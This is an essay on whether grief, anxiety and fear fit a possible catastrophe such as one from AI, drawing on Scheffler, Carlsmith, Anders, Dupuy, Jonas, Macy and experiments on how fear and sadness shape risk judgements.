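The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to think the living might lose much more than their sense of security. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose they will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be appalled and would lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist might stop looking for a cure for cancer if finding it would take longer than humanity has left.

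In this doomsday case, most people's friends and children would die early, which might be enough to explain people's distress. Scheffler therefore turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, but everyone alive can still live out a natural life. He expected apathy and despair to spread anyway, and thought people might stop caring even about things that seem unrelated to the future, such as music or good food. He concluded that our confidence in the value of what we do depends heavily on people who haven't been born yet. In some ways it depends on them more than on our own survival, since we all know we will die and mostly carry on regardless.

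If Scheffler is right, people would lose something before humanity ended. Suppose the world will end in 2030, and a scientist spends this afternoon on a treatment that needs another fifteen years of work. Even if she enjoys the work, it is already wasted as an attempt to cure anyone, so she has something to grieve over before 2030.

But Scheffler was predicting how people would react, and people in despair aren't always right about what is worth doing. If everyone in James's world stopped listening to music, the reason might be that they were depressed, not that music had lost its value. Harry Frankfurt, replying to Scheffler in the same book, argued that much of what we value for its own sake would keep its value. Ruth's daughter, for instance, enjoys playing the piano now and doesn't do it for the sake of future generations.

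Scheffler also stipulates that the end is certain and that people know it, whereas Ruth faces only an even chance of it. This matters a great deal to the scientist. Most experimental drugs fail, but researchers test them anyway because some succeed. An even chance that the world will end halves the chance that her treatment ever cures anyone, but the work is still worth doing. If doctors in the infertile world announced a treatment with an even chance of working, people would probably be eager to test it. Even in James's novel, the belief that there will be no more children turns out to be false when a woman gives birth at the end.

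Scheffler's cases support the claim that if humanity is about to end, people have already lost some of the point of what they are doing, and grief over that would be fitting now. The cases don't show that people lose any of that point merely because the end is possible.

### Anxiety and problematic uncertainty

Anxiety fits an uncertain catastrophe much more easily. In *The Anxious Mind*, the philosopher Charlie Kurth (2018) describes it as an aversive response to "problematic uncertainty". Most uncertainty isn't problematic. People don't worry about whether the number of stars is odd or even, for example, because nothing depends on it. Daniel doesn't know whether everyone he loves will be alive in five years, so his anxiety is the right kind of emotion. That holds even if they are all alive and well in 2031, because he doesn't know now that they will be.

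Kurth and Pihkala applied this account to climate change, and found that people use the word "eco-anxiety" for at least three different things. It can mean being shaken by the size of the threat, worrying about what people will think of you, as when an environmentalist is afraid of sounding preachy, or feeling uneasy about what to do, such as whether to have a child. Kurth and Pihkala concentrate on the last kind, practical eco-anxiety, which they think alerts people to a hard decision and makes them look for information and think it over. In Kurth's example from outside ecology, a doctor recommends a nursing home for a woman with Alzheimer's disease who has always been terrified of them, and her child's unease prompts a search for something better.

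Practical anxiety doesn't depend on doubt about the catastrophe itself. Even if Ruth were sure it was coming, she wouldn't know whether to tell her daughter, or whether to have the second child she had always wanted. It would make sense to be anxious about those decisions.

But Kurth and Pihkala mainly argue that practical eco-anxiety is useful and morally admirable, which doesn't show that it is fitting. They compare a person who denies climate change, a person who doubts it, and a person who worries about having a child because of it. The prospective parent seems the most admirable. But a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports their view that virtue sets no standard of fittingness. A brave person, for instance, may not fear everything that is fearsome. So we can't infer from Greta Thunberg's good character that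 her anxiety is fitting.

It makes more sense to argue that Thunberg's anxiety is admirable because it is fitting than the other way around. Kurth and Pihkala say that she is properly attuned to what is valuable and to what threatens it. If so, her anxiety already fits its object, and that is part of why they admire her. They would then need evidence about the climate to defend their claim about the threat, as Daniel would need evidence about AI.

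Their evidence that uncertainty causes the anxiety is weaker than they suggest. They cite a survey in which people who doubted climate change worried more about it than people who denied it. The doubters were less sure, but unlike the deniers, they also thought there might be a threat. A better test would compare the doubters with people convinced that climate change is happening. If the convinced people worry more, as one would expect, uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

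Questionnaires that mix emotions cause a further problem. Kurth and Pihkala criticise one study that measured eco-anxiety by asking people how afraid, nervous, scared, upset, guilty, ashamed and distressed they felt about global warming. Another scale counts crying because of climate change as a sign of anxiety. Daniel and Ruth might get the same score on such a scale, even if only his feeling is fitting.

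### Seneca's complaint

The Roman Stoic Seneca thought most anxiety was a waste. In his thirteenth letter to his friend Lucilius, he complained that some things torment us more than they should, some before they should, and some when they shouldn't torment us at all. He pointed out that what we dread may never happen. Even if it will, he saw nothing to gain by suffering in advance, since we will suffer soon enough when it arrives.

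A fear can be too strong or about nothing, but it is hard to see how anxiety could come too early. Anxiety about a harm makes sense only before the harm happens. Once the ball has broken the vase, there is nothing left to be anxious about. Seneca's complaint about timing works much better against Ruth, who is responding to a loss before she has suffered it.

Seneca was mostly giving advice about how to suffer less, and that advice can be good even when the fear is accurate. He told Lucilius to weigh his hopes against his fears and, when everything was in doubt, to believe what he preferred, leaning towards hope even if the case for fear was stronger. Someone who followed this advice would probably sleep better, but he would also believe that a danger was smaller than his evidence suggested.

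Seneca also assumed there would be time to suffer later, but a sudden extinction might leave none. Someone who put off all distress about it might therefore never feel any. That is a good reason to put it off if they only want to be comfortable, but it doesn't help if they want their feelings to match the facts.

### How strong the feeling should be

Even if Daniel's anxiety is the right kind of emotion, he may have too much or too little of it. Kurth describes how the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh uses his own anxiety when he removes a tumour. Marsh's anxiety rises as he cuts closer to healthy tissue, and when it does, he stops. After more than 400 operations, he regards this as experience. His anxiety seems to have about the right intensity, and he has had many chances to learn what that is.

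Daniel has had none. It is also unclear how much fear would be fitting. If fear should be proportional to the harm, the possible death of everyone calls for more fear than anyone could feel, and even a small part of it would leave a person unable to do everyday things like getting dressed.

Feelings can also fade while their causes remain. Schönherr imagines a man who loses his wife, recovers within about a month and soon finds a new partner. Many people would feel that he recovered too quickly for so great a loss. His resilience is good for him, but his wife is still dead. Schönherr rejects the conclusion that people therefore grieve less than is fitting. He points out that a reason for grief depends on what the griever values. That could mean how much the man loved his wife when she was alive or how much he loves her now. If it means how much he loves her now, less grief may become fitting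 as his love fades.

Daniel can't use that excuse. Suppose by March he is sleeping normally, though the odds haven't changed and he loves his family as much as ever. If fit is the only standard, he was either too frightened in November or not frightened enough in March.

### Carlsmith on fear that people can foresee

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, proposed that people who expect to be more frightened later should ask whether they are worried enough now. He observed that many people become much more worried when a company releases an impressive new system. That makes sense if the system surprised them, but if they expected AI to improve, they could have worried earlier.

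Carlsmith noticed the problem in himself. He had estimated a 65 per cent chance of advanced AI systems that could plan and act for themselves by 2070, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from them by then. These numbers implied that if such systems arrived, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8 per cent. He realised that he expected to be much more scared than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate.

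He blames the gap between what people believe and what they can picture. Young men going to war may agree that the trenches will be awful but still be shocked by the smell of gas. In one of his examples, a person gives an 80 per cent chance that GPT-6, then unreleased, will be frighteningly clever. From a distance, she puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't, or 18 per cent overall. If she would raise the 20 per cent to 50 on meeting a frighteningly clever GPT-6, her overall figure should be 42 per cent now.

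The reasoning rests on a rule of probability. A consistent person's credence today equals the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she will move to either C₁ or C₂, and gives C₁ a probability of q, then

C = q · C₁ + (1 − q) · C₂

Suppose Daniel's brother puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and expects next year's evidence to move him either to 50 per cent or to zero. To be consistent, he must give the first outcome a 20 per cent chance and the second an 80 per cent chance, because 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10. Although he can predict that he will probably become less worried, he can't expect his credence to rise on average.

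If the brother thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he will be at 50 per cent next year, his credence should already be at least 30 per cent. Carlsmith's general limit is that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will grow x times larger. A rise from 10 to 50 per cent is a fivefold increase, so the brother can give it at most a one in five chance.

Some people can still expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of dying at 8 per cent. A mile downstream she will learn whether there is a waterfall. Most likely there is, and her estimate will rise to 10 per cent, although she will probably survive. If it rises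 to 50 per cent instead, either she has learned something unexpected or she wasn't taking the waterfall seriously before.

The rule also assumes her later self will judge better. Carlsmith makes an exception for someone with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't raise his estimate of the chance of a crash now just because he knows it will be much higher once he is on board. Carlsmith tends to trust his own future self about AI, because that self will have seen more, but he admits this is a judgement call.

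### Why the rule may not apply to feelings

People who break the rule about credences are inconsistent, and someone could in principle take money from them. In Carlsmith's example, a man agrees that if GPT-6 is frighteningly clever, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, because he expects to think the ticket is worth $20 by then. When the time comes, he thinks it is worth $50 but has to sell it for $30 anyway. But nobody can exploit a fear this way unless it affects what the frightened person believes or chooses.

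The rule would carry over to fear if fear simply rose in step with credence. But anxiety also seems to depend on uncertainty, which can fall on average while credence does not. At 10 per cent, Daniel's brother has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Next year he has a 20 per cent chance of being at even odds, with 1 bit, and an 80 per cent chance of having no uncertainty, so his expected credence is still 10 per cent but his expected uncertainty is only 0.2 bits. If he tried to be only as anxious now as he expects to be then, he would be less anxious than his present uncertainty warrants.

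Fear also grows as a danger gets closer. A woman due to have heart surgery in June can predict in January that she will be terrified on the morning of the operation. She doesn't have to be terrified in January, even though the odds are the same.

The rule looks plainly wrong for grief. Most thirty-year-olds expect to grieve for their parents one day, and they are usually right, but it doesn't follow that they should grieve now, while their parents are well. Carlsmith's own discussion of death is subtler. He thinks a person who expects that a terminal diagnosis would teach her what matters should try to learn it now. She could do that by calling her parents, without mourning them.

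Daniel's brother would do best to treat a feeling he can foresee as a reason to check his beliefs. If he says the chance of disaster is 10 per cent but expects the next AI system to terrify him, he may not really believe his number. Or the system may just be more vivid than a forecast, and 10 per cent may still be right. Carlsmith warns that making a disaster more vivid isn't always productive, and he treats staying motivated and avoiding depression as a separate skill.

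Ruth can check her beliefs in the same way, because the limit applies to hope as well as to fear. Suppose she is now 99 per cent sure of the catastrophe. To return to even odds, her confidence in a good outcome would have to rise fiftyfold, from 1 to 50 per cent, so she should think there is at most a 2 per cent chance that this will ever happen. Yet she might well return to even odds if governments agreed to slow AI down. To be 99 per cent sure, she would have to think it almost impossible that governments, or anyone else, will ever give her that much hope.

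## Mourning a catastrophe in advance in order to prevent it

Ruth's grief might do some good even if it doesn't fit a loss that may never happen. If enough people mourned a catastrophe in advance, they might take it seriously enough to prevent it. The philosopher Günther Anders expressed this hope in a story about Noah, and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later based a theory of warning on it.

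### Noah puts on sackcloth

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy quotes the story at length. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man mourning his child or his wife may do, and walks into the city. A small crowd gathers and asks who has died. He replies that many people have, and that his listeners are the dead. This amuses them. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." After the flood nobody will be left to grieve, so he has come "to mourn tomorrow's dead today". Then he goes home, takes off the sackcloth, washes his face and goes to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false". A roofer joins them later because it is raining over the mountains.

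Noah's mourning is a performance. He stops when he gets home, which Ruth can't do, and it's unclear from the story whether he felt any grief while performing. The carpenter and the roofer are probably frightened rather than grieving, and the roofer also has some evidence, since he has noticed the rain.

Building an ark won't stop the flood, but can only ensure that someone is left to mourn. So the story of Noah works better as a story about surviving a catastrophe, though Dupuy takes it to be about averting one.

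### Making more than people can imagine

Anders was a German Jew who had fled the Nazis, and for him the atomic bombs of 1945 began the final age of history, however long it might last. *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders* (Mosshammer, 2012) describes a text Anders wrote in New York in 1946, prompted by a roommate's poor health. Anders thought that people now feared dying less than they feared for whatever they would leave behind. Tears had already been shed for the last human being, and he wanted to make them unnecessary.

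In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) told readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom". He argued that people can now make more than they can imagine, and imagine more than they can feel. At best, he thought, a person can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people with no trouble. A soldier with a bayonet sees the other man's face, while an engineer who designs one valve of a bomb never comes near anything that might make him hesitate.

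Anders thought the division of labour made this worse. People assume that nuclear weapons are a matter for politicians and generals, so they think they have no right to fear them, and soon that they have no need to. He argued that nobody is competent to deal with the end of the world, so everyone has an equal right to worry about it. He called his time an age of "inability to fear", though other writers complained of an age of fear, and he told readers to force themselves to be as afraid as the danger warranted.

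He was probably right that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of dead, though he based this on reflection rather than experiment. But it doesn't follow that people fail to act because they feel too little. A voter could decide to oppose nuclear weapons after a simple calculation, much as she insures her house against fire without feeling afraid.

Anders had good reason to ask his readers for fear, even though the Noah of his parable wears mourning. Even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to make them, so somebody would have to prevent nuclear war every day, forever. Fear suits that task better than grief does, because people trying to prevent a war have to believe it hasn't happened yet.

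### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy starts from the fact that people can know about a catastrophe without believing in it. When he wrote, scientists had been warning about global warming for more than a quarter of a century with little effect. Dupuy thinks the real obstacle to action is this disbelief, rather than scientific uncertainty. The precautionary principle, which tells governments not to let such uncertainty delay action against serious environmental damage, more or less assumes that people are waiting for scientists to be surer. But half of the uncertainty about how hot the planet will be in 2100, he points out, is uncertainty about what people will do to cut emissions. He says it would be absurd to explain people's inaction by their not knowing how they will act.

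Dupuy blames the way people picture time. Shores (2022) explains in *Diabolical Diagramming* that people usually picture the future as a branching tree, in which no branch is real until events reach it. Someone who hears a warning can therefore always imagine a branch where things go well. Dupuy writes in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* that a future that isn't real contains nothing to fear or hope for.

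Dupuy's remedy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is to think of the catastrophe as part of a future that is as fixed as the past. He asks people to imagine themselves living after it and looking back, as Noah does when he speaks of the flood as something that will have been. Once the catastrophe seems inevitable, they find it credible, and so they put all their intelligence and determination into stopping it. If they succeed, the forecast that prompted them to act turns out to be false.

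Ordinary prevention treats the future as branching into several possible outcomes. A town that builds a sea wall treats the flood as one of them, and if the wall holds, the flood remains something that could have happened but didn't. The engineer who warned the council told them what the future would be like without a wall, without claiming to know what would actually happen. Dupuy compares such warnings to traffic reports, which describe congested roads partly to keep drivers off them. Jurkovic's letter is a warning of the same kind, since he gives even odds on the assumption that nobody slows the technology down.

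Dupuy thinks people find these warnings too easy to ignore. But he doesn't compare them with warnings that present the disaster as fated, and slow action on the climate has other explanations, such as oil profits. Towns build sea walls, and parents vaccinate their children against diseases the children would probably never have caught. Neither needs to believe that the harm is certain. Experiments on alarming messages can test Dupuy's claim more directly than these examples.

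### Why Jonas preferred the worse forecast

Hans Jonas, who had studied with Anders at Marburg, also wanted people to take forecasts of disaster more seriously, but he didn't ask them to believe in fate. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) argues that when the survival of humanity is at stake, these forecasts should count for more than hopeful ones. Nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of a new technology, so an optimist and a pessimist may both have a reasonable case. But wrongly believing the optimist could leave nobody alive to correct the error, while wrongly believing the pessimist means missing some benefits.

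Jonas compared this to gambling. A man may bet his own savings, but not the existence of everyone else, including people who haven't been born and can't agree to the bet. Jonas allowed an exception for a gamble that might save people from an even greater evil, but not for one that would merely make them better off. Suppose a technology has a 99 per cent chance of making everybody rich and a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. Jonas would refuse it, even if he believed it would probably turn out well.

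He also thought people had a duty to feel something about these forecasts. Harm to people who will live in two hundred years doesn't frighten anyone spontaneously, so people today have to picture it and let the picture affect them. He thought this would teach them what they valued, since people often notice how much something matters only when they imagine losing it.

Jonas's rule is much less helpful when every choice comes with a terrible forecast. If a country closes its nuclear power stations, it avoids a reactor accident but may burn more coal and warm the planet. To decide which forecast to follow, its government has to compare how likely the two are, and he thought nobody could do that reliably.

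### Believing in a fate one hopes to escape

The carpenter must have thought that Noah could still be wrong, because he offered to help prove him wrong by building the ark. If he had believed every word Noah said, he would have stayed at home, since there is no point in building an ark if everyone will be dead tomorrow.

Shores reports that Dupuy accepts this difficulty: people who thought the catastrophe would strike whatever they did would be hopeless and might as well do nothing. Dupuy therefore fixes a future moment from which people look back on the catastrophe, rather than the catastrophe itself, and leaves the date open. In Shores's simplified version, the catastrophe is bound to come one day, but people have a reason to act because they can keep putting it off. A man with an incurable illness takes his tablets for the same reason.

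According to Shores, Dupuy thinks a theory of time should be consistent and useful, not true. He cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that we might choose one geometry over another because it was more convenient. An engineer can use a convenient geometry without believing anything about the shape of space, but doomsaying is supposed to work by making people believe that the catastrophe is real. It's hard to believe something merely because the belief would be useful, just as it would be hard for a prisoner to admire his torturer merely because doing so would free him. Someone could deceive others into believing in the catastrophe, but then it would be hard to call the doomsaying enlightened, as Dupuy does.

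Successful prevention creates a further problem, because if everyone knew that it would work perfectly, they would have nothing to fear and might stop preventing. Dupuy therefore leaves room for chance, so that the possibility of an accident keeps people alert. He wants an image of the future that is frightening and credible enough to make people block the catastrophe, barring an accident. In a passage quoted by Shores, he writes that if people don't tempt fate "there is a chance that it will forget about us", perhaps for a very long time, though not for ever. Dupuy finds the same mixture of chance and fate in Greek tragedy. When Oedipus happens to meet his father at a crossroads and kills him, the killing seems to be both an accident and his destiny.

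A small model, which is not Dupuy's own, shows what kind of forecast can survive being believed. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent if nobody worries about it, and that the higher the announced probability p, the harder people work to reduce the danger. The actual probability is then

a = 0.9 − 0.8p

If Noah announces that the catastrophe is certain (p = 1), its actual chance falls to 10 per cent. If he announces that there is no danger (p = 0), it stays at 90 per cent. The only forecast that stays accurate after people react to it is 50 per cent, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. If people reacted ten times as strongly, the accurate forecast would be 10 per cent. A forecast of certain catastrophe could be accurate only if people's efforts made no difference. An honest forecaster who accounts for her audience's reaction must therefore leave some chance of both disaster and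 escape.

Dupuy wouldn't put it in terms of odds, because he regards each possible catastrophe as a singular event rather than a random one. But his later work on nuclear deterrence seems to reach a similar conclusion. Stanford University's *Books in Brief* (2023) summarises *The War That Must Not Occur* as arguing that once a major catastrophe appears possible, people must assume it will occur. The Philosophical Salon prints a version of the argument in which the fixed future contains both a nuclear war and the absence of one. In this version, the war's presence in the future gives deterrence a chance to work, while the war's absence means the enemies aren't bound to destroy each other. No one can know in advance which will become actual.

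This restores a reason to act, but it removes the certainty that made Noah's sackcloth seem appropriate. Someone who believes that both outcomes lie ahead, and that only time will settle which one happens, is in much the same position as Daniel and would more naturally be anxious than mourn.

Treating a catastrophe as fated can also make it more likely. A president who is sure the other side will launch its missiles has a reason to launch first. Dupuy himself observes that if investors could foresee when a financial bubble would burst, it would burst as soon as they foresaw it. Their forecast would ruin them sooner, unlike Noah's, which helps people escape the flood.

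People who believe in the same catastrophe may respond to it quite differently. Shores retells an anecdote from the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men had invited to talk about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and they spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed. They took the catastrophe seriously but planned to escape it, which made them more like Noah than most campaigners are. Shores worries that ordinary people who notice how much power is on the other side will lose heart, and Dupuy has admitted that his proposal is not a blueprint for political action.

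### The cost of a false alarm

In the Bible, God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, and Jonah runs away. According to Shores, Dupuy thinks Jonah ran because he foresaw that the people would repent, that God would spare them, and that he would then look like a false prophet. The story ends more or less this way.

Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock people like Jonah. In a passage that Dupuy quotes, he wrote that a prophecy of doom is made to prevent the doom, and said of such prophets, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Anders likewise wrote, according to The Brooklyn Rail, that he had published his predictions to prevent them from coming true.

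Suppose that a town can't tell whether its new forecaster is an expert or a crank, and thinks the two equally likely. When an expert warns of a flood, the chance of one is 90 per cent without a sea wall and 10 per cent with it. When a crank warns of a flood, there is no danger at all. The forecaster gives a warning and the town stays dry. The chance that he is an expert is now:

| | Before the warning | After a dry year |
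|---|---|---|
| **Town ignored him** | 50% | 9% |
| **Town built the wall** | 50% | 47% |

If a town builds a wall because someone warned of a flood, and no flood follows, the townspeople have hardly any reason to trust him less. Jonas was therefore right that a warning people heed shouldn't be held against the person who gave it. But the townspeople also have no reason to trust him more, since a crank could claim the same credit as an expert. To tell the two apart, they need other evidence, such as tide records or what happened in a neighbouring town that built no wall.

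Programmers spent much of the late 1990s repairing computers that stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the alarm had been a hoax. The programmers answered that their repairs had worked, which was surely true of some systems. But countries that had done far less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the work may have been unnecessary.

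The forecaster's warning in the example leaves open the possibility that a wall could prevent the flood. A dry year refutes a prophet who says that the flood will come whatever anyone does. Shores explains how Dupuy tries to avoid this problem. If someone says in 2026 that the catastrophe will have happened by 2050, the statement can be true for 24 years and become false only when 2050 arrives without a catastrophe. Philosophers may find this consistent, but most townspeople would say that the prophet had been wrong all along, and would be slower to listen next time. A warning that begins with "unless we act" may frighten them less, but it would leave them more willing to listen to the next warning.

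### Joanna Macy's despair workshops

Noah mourned in front of other people to change what they did. In the anti-nuclear movement of the late 1970s and 1980s, Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism, ran workshops where participants did the mourning themselves. She described the method in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983).

By despair Macy meant losing the assumption that humanity is bound to pull through, not being certain of doom. Ruth has lost this assumption, and so has Daniel, though he feels the loss as fear. Macy thought that most people had some of this pain and hid it because they were afraid of seeming morbid, or of breaking down and never recovering. Hiding it took effort and made them numb, so they turned away from news that ought to have concerned them. She believed that if they could express the pain among others who felt it too, they would find that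 they could bear it and would have more energy to act.

The participants often began in pairs. One completed an unfinished sentence, perhaps about how she felt when she thought of the world her children would inherit, and kept talking for a few minutes while her partner listened without replying. Then they swapped roles. Later the whole group shared their fears and grief, and people might weep or shout. Towards the end they imagined the future they wanted and planned what each would do when they got home.

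In a later exercise, the Truth Mandala, people sit in a circle around four objects and enter the middle to pick one up and speak. A stone stands for fear, dead leaves for sorrow, a stick for anger and an empty bowl for the need for something missing. Daniel would probably pick up the stone and Ruth the leaves. Macy wanted participants to notice that each feeling has another side, since people grieve only for what they love.

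The workshops don't require anyone to believe that the bombs will fall, so they avoid the main difficulty with Dupuy's proposal. It is less clear that they work. The evidence comes mostly from participants and group leaders, who often describe feeling relieved, less alone and readier to act. But people who give up a weekend to talk about nuclear war are probably close to acting already. They also make friends with activists there, which might have drawn them into the movement even without the mourning. And participants who were already depressed might have left feeling worse without telling the organisers.

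For a fairer test, researchers could invite a random half of the people on a waiting list to a workshop now and the rest a year later, and count how many in each group joined a campaign, gave money or wrote to a politician in the meantime. A third group could have a weekend of planning and good company with no mourning. Nobody seems to have run a trial of this kind on Macy's workshops.

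## What fear and sadness do to judgement and action

Anders wanted to frighten people and Macy wanted them to grieve, and both expected the feeling to lead to action. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, but their experiments mostly use a story or film clip to produce fear or sadness that soon wears off. Psychologists have also surveyed people with lasting worries, especially about the climate, but a survey can't show whether worrying changed what those people did. Daniel's anxiety and Ruth's grief have lasted much longer than an experiment, and neither of them was randomly assigned an emotion.

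### Risk as feelings

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that people both judge a risk and have feelings about it, and that when the two disagree, people often act on their feelings. Standard theories of choice, by contrast, treat any fear that people feel while choosing as a by-product.

Judgements and feelings about a risk can disagree because they depend on different things. People judge a risk mainly by the size of the harm and its probability, but their feelings depend more on how vividly they can picture the harm, how soon it might come and whether anything like it has happened to them. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, feelings hardly respond to changes in probability. Someone can know that flying is safer than driving and still be terrified on a plane but not in a car.

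If they are right, Daniel would have been almost as frightened by a letter that put the odds at 25 per cent. The experiment on snakes under rocks seems to conflict with this, since people's stress changed with the odds of a shock, but those volunteers knew the odds from experience, while Daniel has only a number in a letter.

Some evidence that feelings guide choices comes from people who lack those feelings. In an experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but occasionally cost so much that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. The other two paid only $50 a card but were safer. After some practice, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they drew from a risky deck. Patients with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, but they didn't sweat before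 risky draws, soon returned to the risky decks after a loss, and often went bankrupt.

Loewenstein and colleagues concede that brain damage could have caused the lack of fear and the bad choices separately. They also point out that the experimenters designed the game so that fear would help. If the risky decks had paid better on average, the patients would have beaten everyone else. Many employees, by contrast, have given up large gains by keeping their retirement savings in safe funds because shares frightened them.

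Fear can also make people choose the greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the year after the attacks. The people who chose to drive had good reason to see terrorism as a danger, but they could picture a hijacking more vividly than a car crash.

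Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk. They could stay in the taxi or walk the remaining five miles. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 on average and predicted 3.16 for the average student. They also thought they were more likely than the average student to get out. The researchers took this as a sign that people's own feelings make them cautious, and that they underestimate those feelings in others. But people also tend to think they are more sensible than average, which would explain the same answers.

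### Fear, anger and the odds

Fear might also change how people judge risks that have nothing to do with what frightened them. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that an emotion predisposes people to see new situations the way they saw the one that caused it. Fear involves feeling uncertain and not in control, so frightened people should see other situations that way too, and expect the worst. Anger is just as unpleasant, but it involves feeling certain and in control, so angry people should be more optimistic.

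Lerner and Keltner tested this in four studies. In one, 75 students chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average. Generally fearful students tended to prefer the certain option, while generally angry ones tended to prefer the gamble. In a larger study, 601 people estimated their chances of various events in their own lives, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy, and the fearful ones were more pessimistic.

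These results are correlations between people's temperaments and their answers. Fearful people may differ from others in many ways, and some may have had good reason to expect a heart attack. Lerner and Keltner induced fear and anger only in the fourth study, where they reported that the two emotions had opposite effects, matching the earlier correlations.

Nobody published a direct replication for about two decades. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, then repeated the first three studies with 780 American adults online. They reported correlations, which measure how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Fear had a correlation of −0.39 with optimism about one's own future, so fearful people were clearly more pessimistic. But its correlation with choosing the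 gamble was only −0.03, so they were no more cautious when choosing between the two programmes.

The results for anger are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues report that angry people were more optimistic, as Lerner and Keltner had claimed, but only after they adjusted for how fearful and how happy each person was. Without the adjustment, angry people were slightly more pessimistic (the correlation between anger and optimism was −0.15), because people who are often angry also tend to be often afraid. So anger may go with optimism among people who are equally fearful and equally happy, but not among people in general.

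They also tested hope. By Lerner and Keltner's reasoning, hope should resemble fear in some respects, because a hopeful person is also uncertain and not fully in control. But hopeful people were more optimistic even about ambiguous events. This may be because the questionnaire was based on a definition of hope as a sense that one can plan for and reach one's goals, which is close to feeling in control.

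After peer review, Peer Community in Registered Reports published a recommendation fairly titled *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. Lu and colleagues left out the fourth study, so they can't say whether people's estimates change when you make them afraid.

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 68 samples with 9,544 people in total. Fear had an average correlation of 0.22 with taking fewer risks or judging risks to be greater. In the experiments that made people afraid, the average was only about 0.15, which is roughly what you would see if 57 out of 100 frightened people chose the safe option, compared with 43 out of 100 calm people.

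The results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risks. More intense fear didn't produce larger effects. Wake and colleagues included only incidental fear, meaning fear unrelated to the decision, such as fear from a film clip shown before a gambling task. They also found that researchers rarely distinguish fear from anxiety when measuring them. Their average is therefore a poor guide to how Daniel's anxiety about AI affects his decisions about it.

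Many of the early experiments were also small. *Credibility of results in emotion science* (2024), an analysis of papers in two leading emotion journals, concludes that selection bias and low statistical power are still problems. If journals prefer striking results, they are more likely to publish a small study when it happens to find a large effect.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports a larger study of a threat people were actually worried about, using a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the September 11th attacks. Fear raised people's estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This was true both of emotions people already felt and of those produced in the experiment. The study is better evidence about public fear than a laboratory gamble, though it measured the precautions people planned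 rather than those they took.

### Sadness, rewards and doing nothing

Sadness has different effects. In three experiments in Raghunathan and Pham's *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal* (1999), people chose between gambles or between jobs. Anxious people tended to choose the option with lower risk and lower reward, while sad people tended to choose the one with higher risk and higher reward. For example, given a 60 per cent chance of $5 or a 30 per cent chance of $10, both worth $3 on average, an anxious person would lean towards the first and a sad person towards the second.

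Raghunathan and Pham's explanation is that anxious people want to reduce their uncertainty, while sad people, who feel that they have lost something, want something to replace it. This fits the idea that anxiety is about danger and sadness is about loss. In gambles like these, the option with the larger prize is also the riskier one, so sad people may accept the risk only because they want the prize.

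Amos Tversky and Eric Johnson found that people who had just read a sad newspaper article estimated a higher risk of death from floods, disease and other causes than people who had read a happy one. A sad person may therefore choose the bigger gamble even while thinking the world more dangerous.

Sad people may also want rewards sooner. Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber (2013) made some participants sad and offered them a choice between money now and a larger sum later. To get money immediately, the typical sad participant gave up more of the later sum than people in a neutral mood did. If sadness had the same effect on someone who expects a catastrophe, she might spend what she would otherwise have saved. But a person who expects to die in 2030 has a reason to spend sooner even if she isn't sad, so her spending wouldn't show how sadness affected her.

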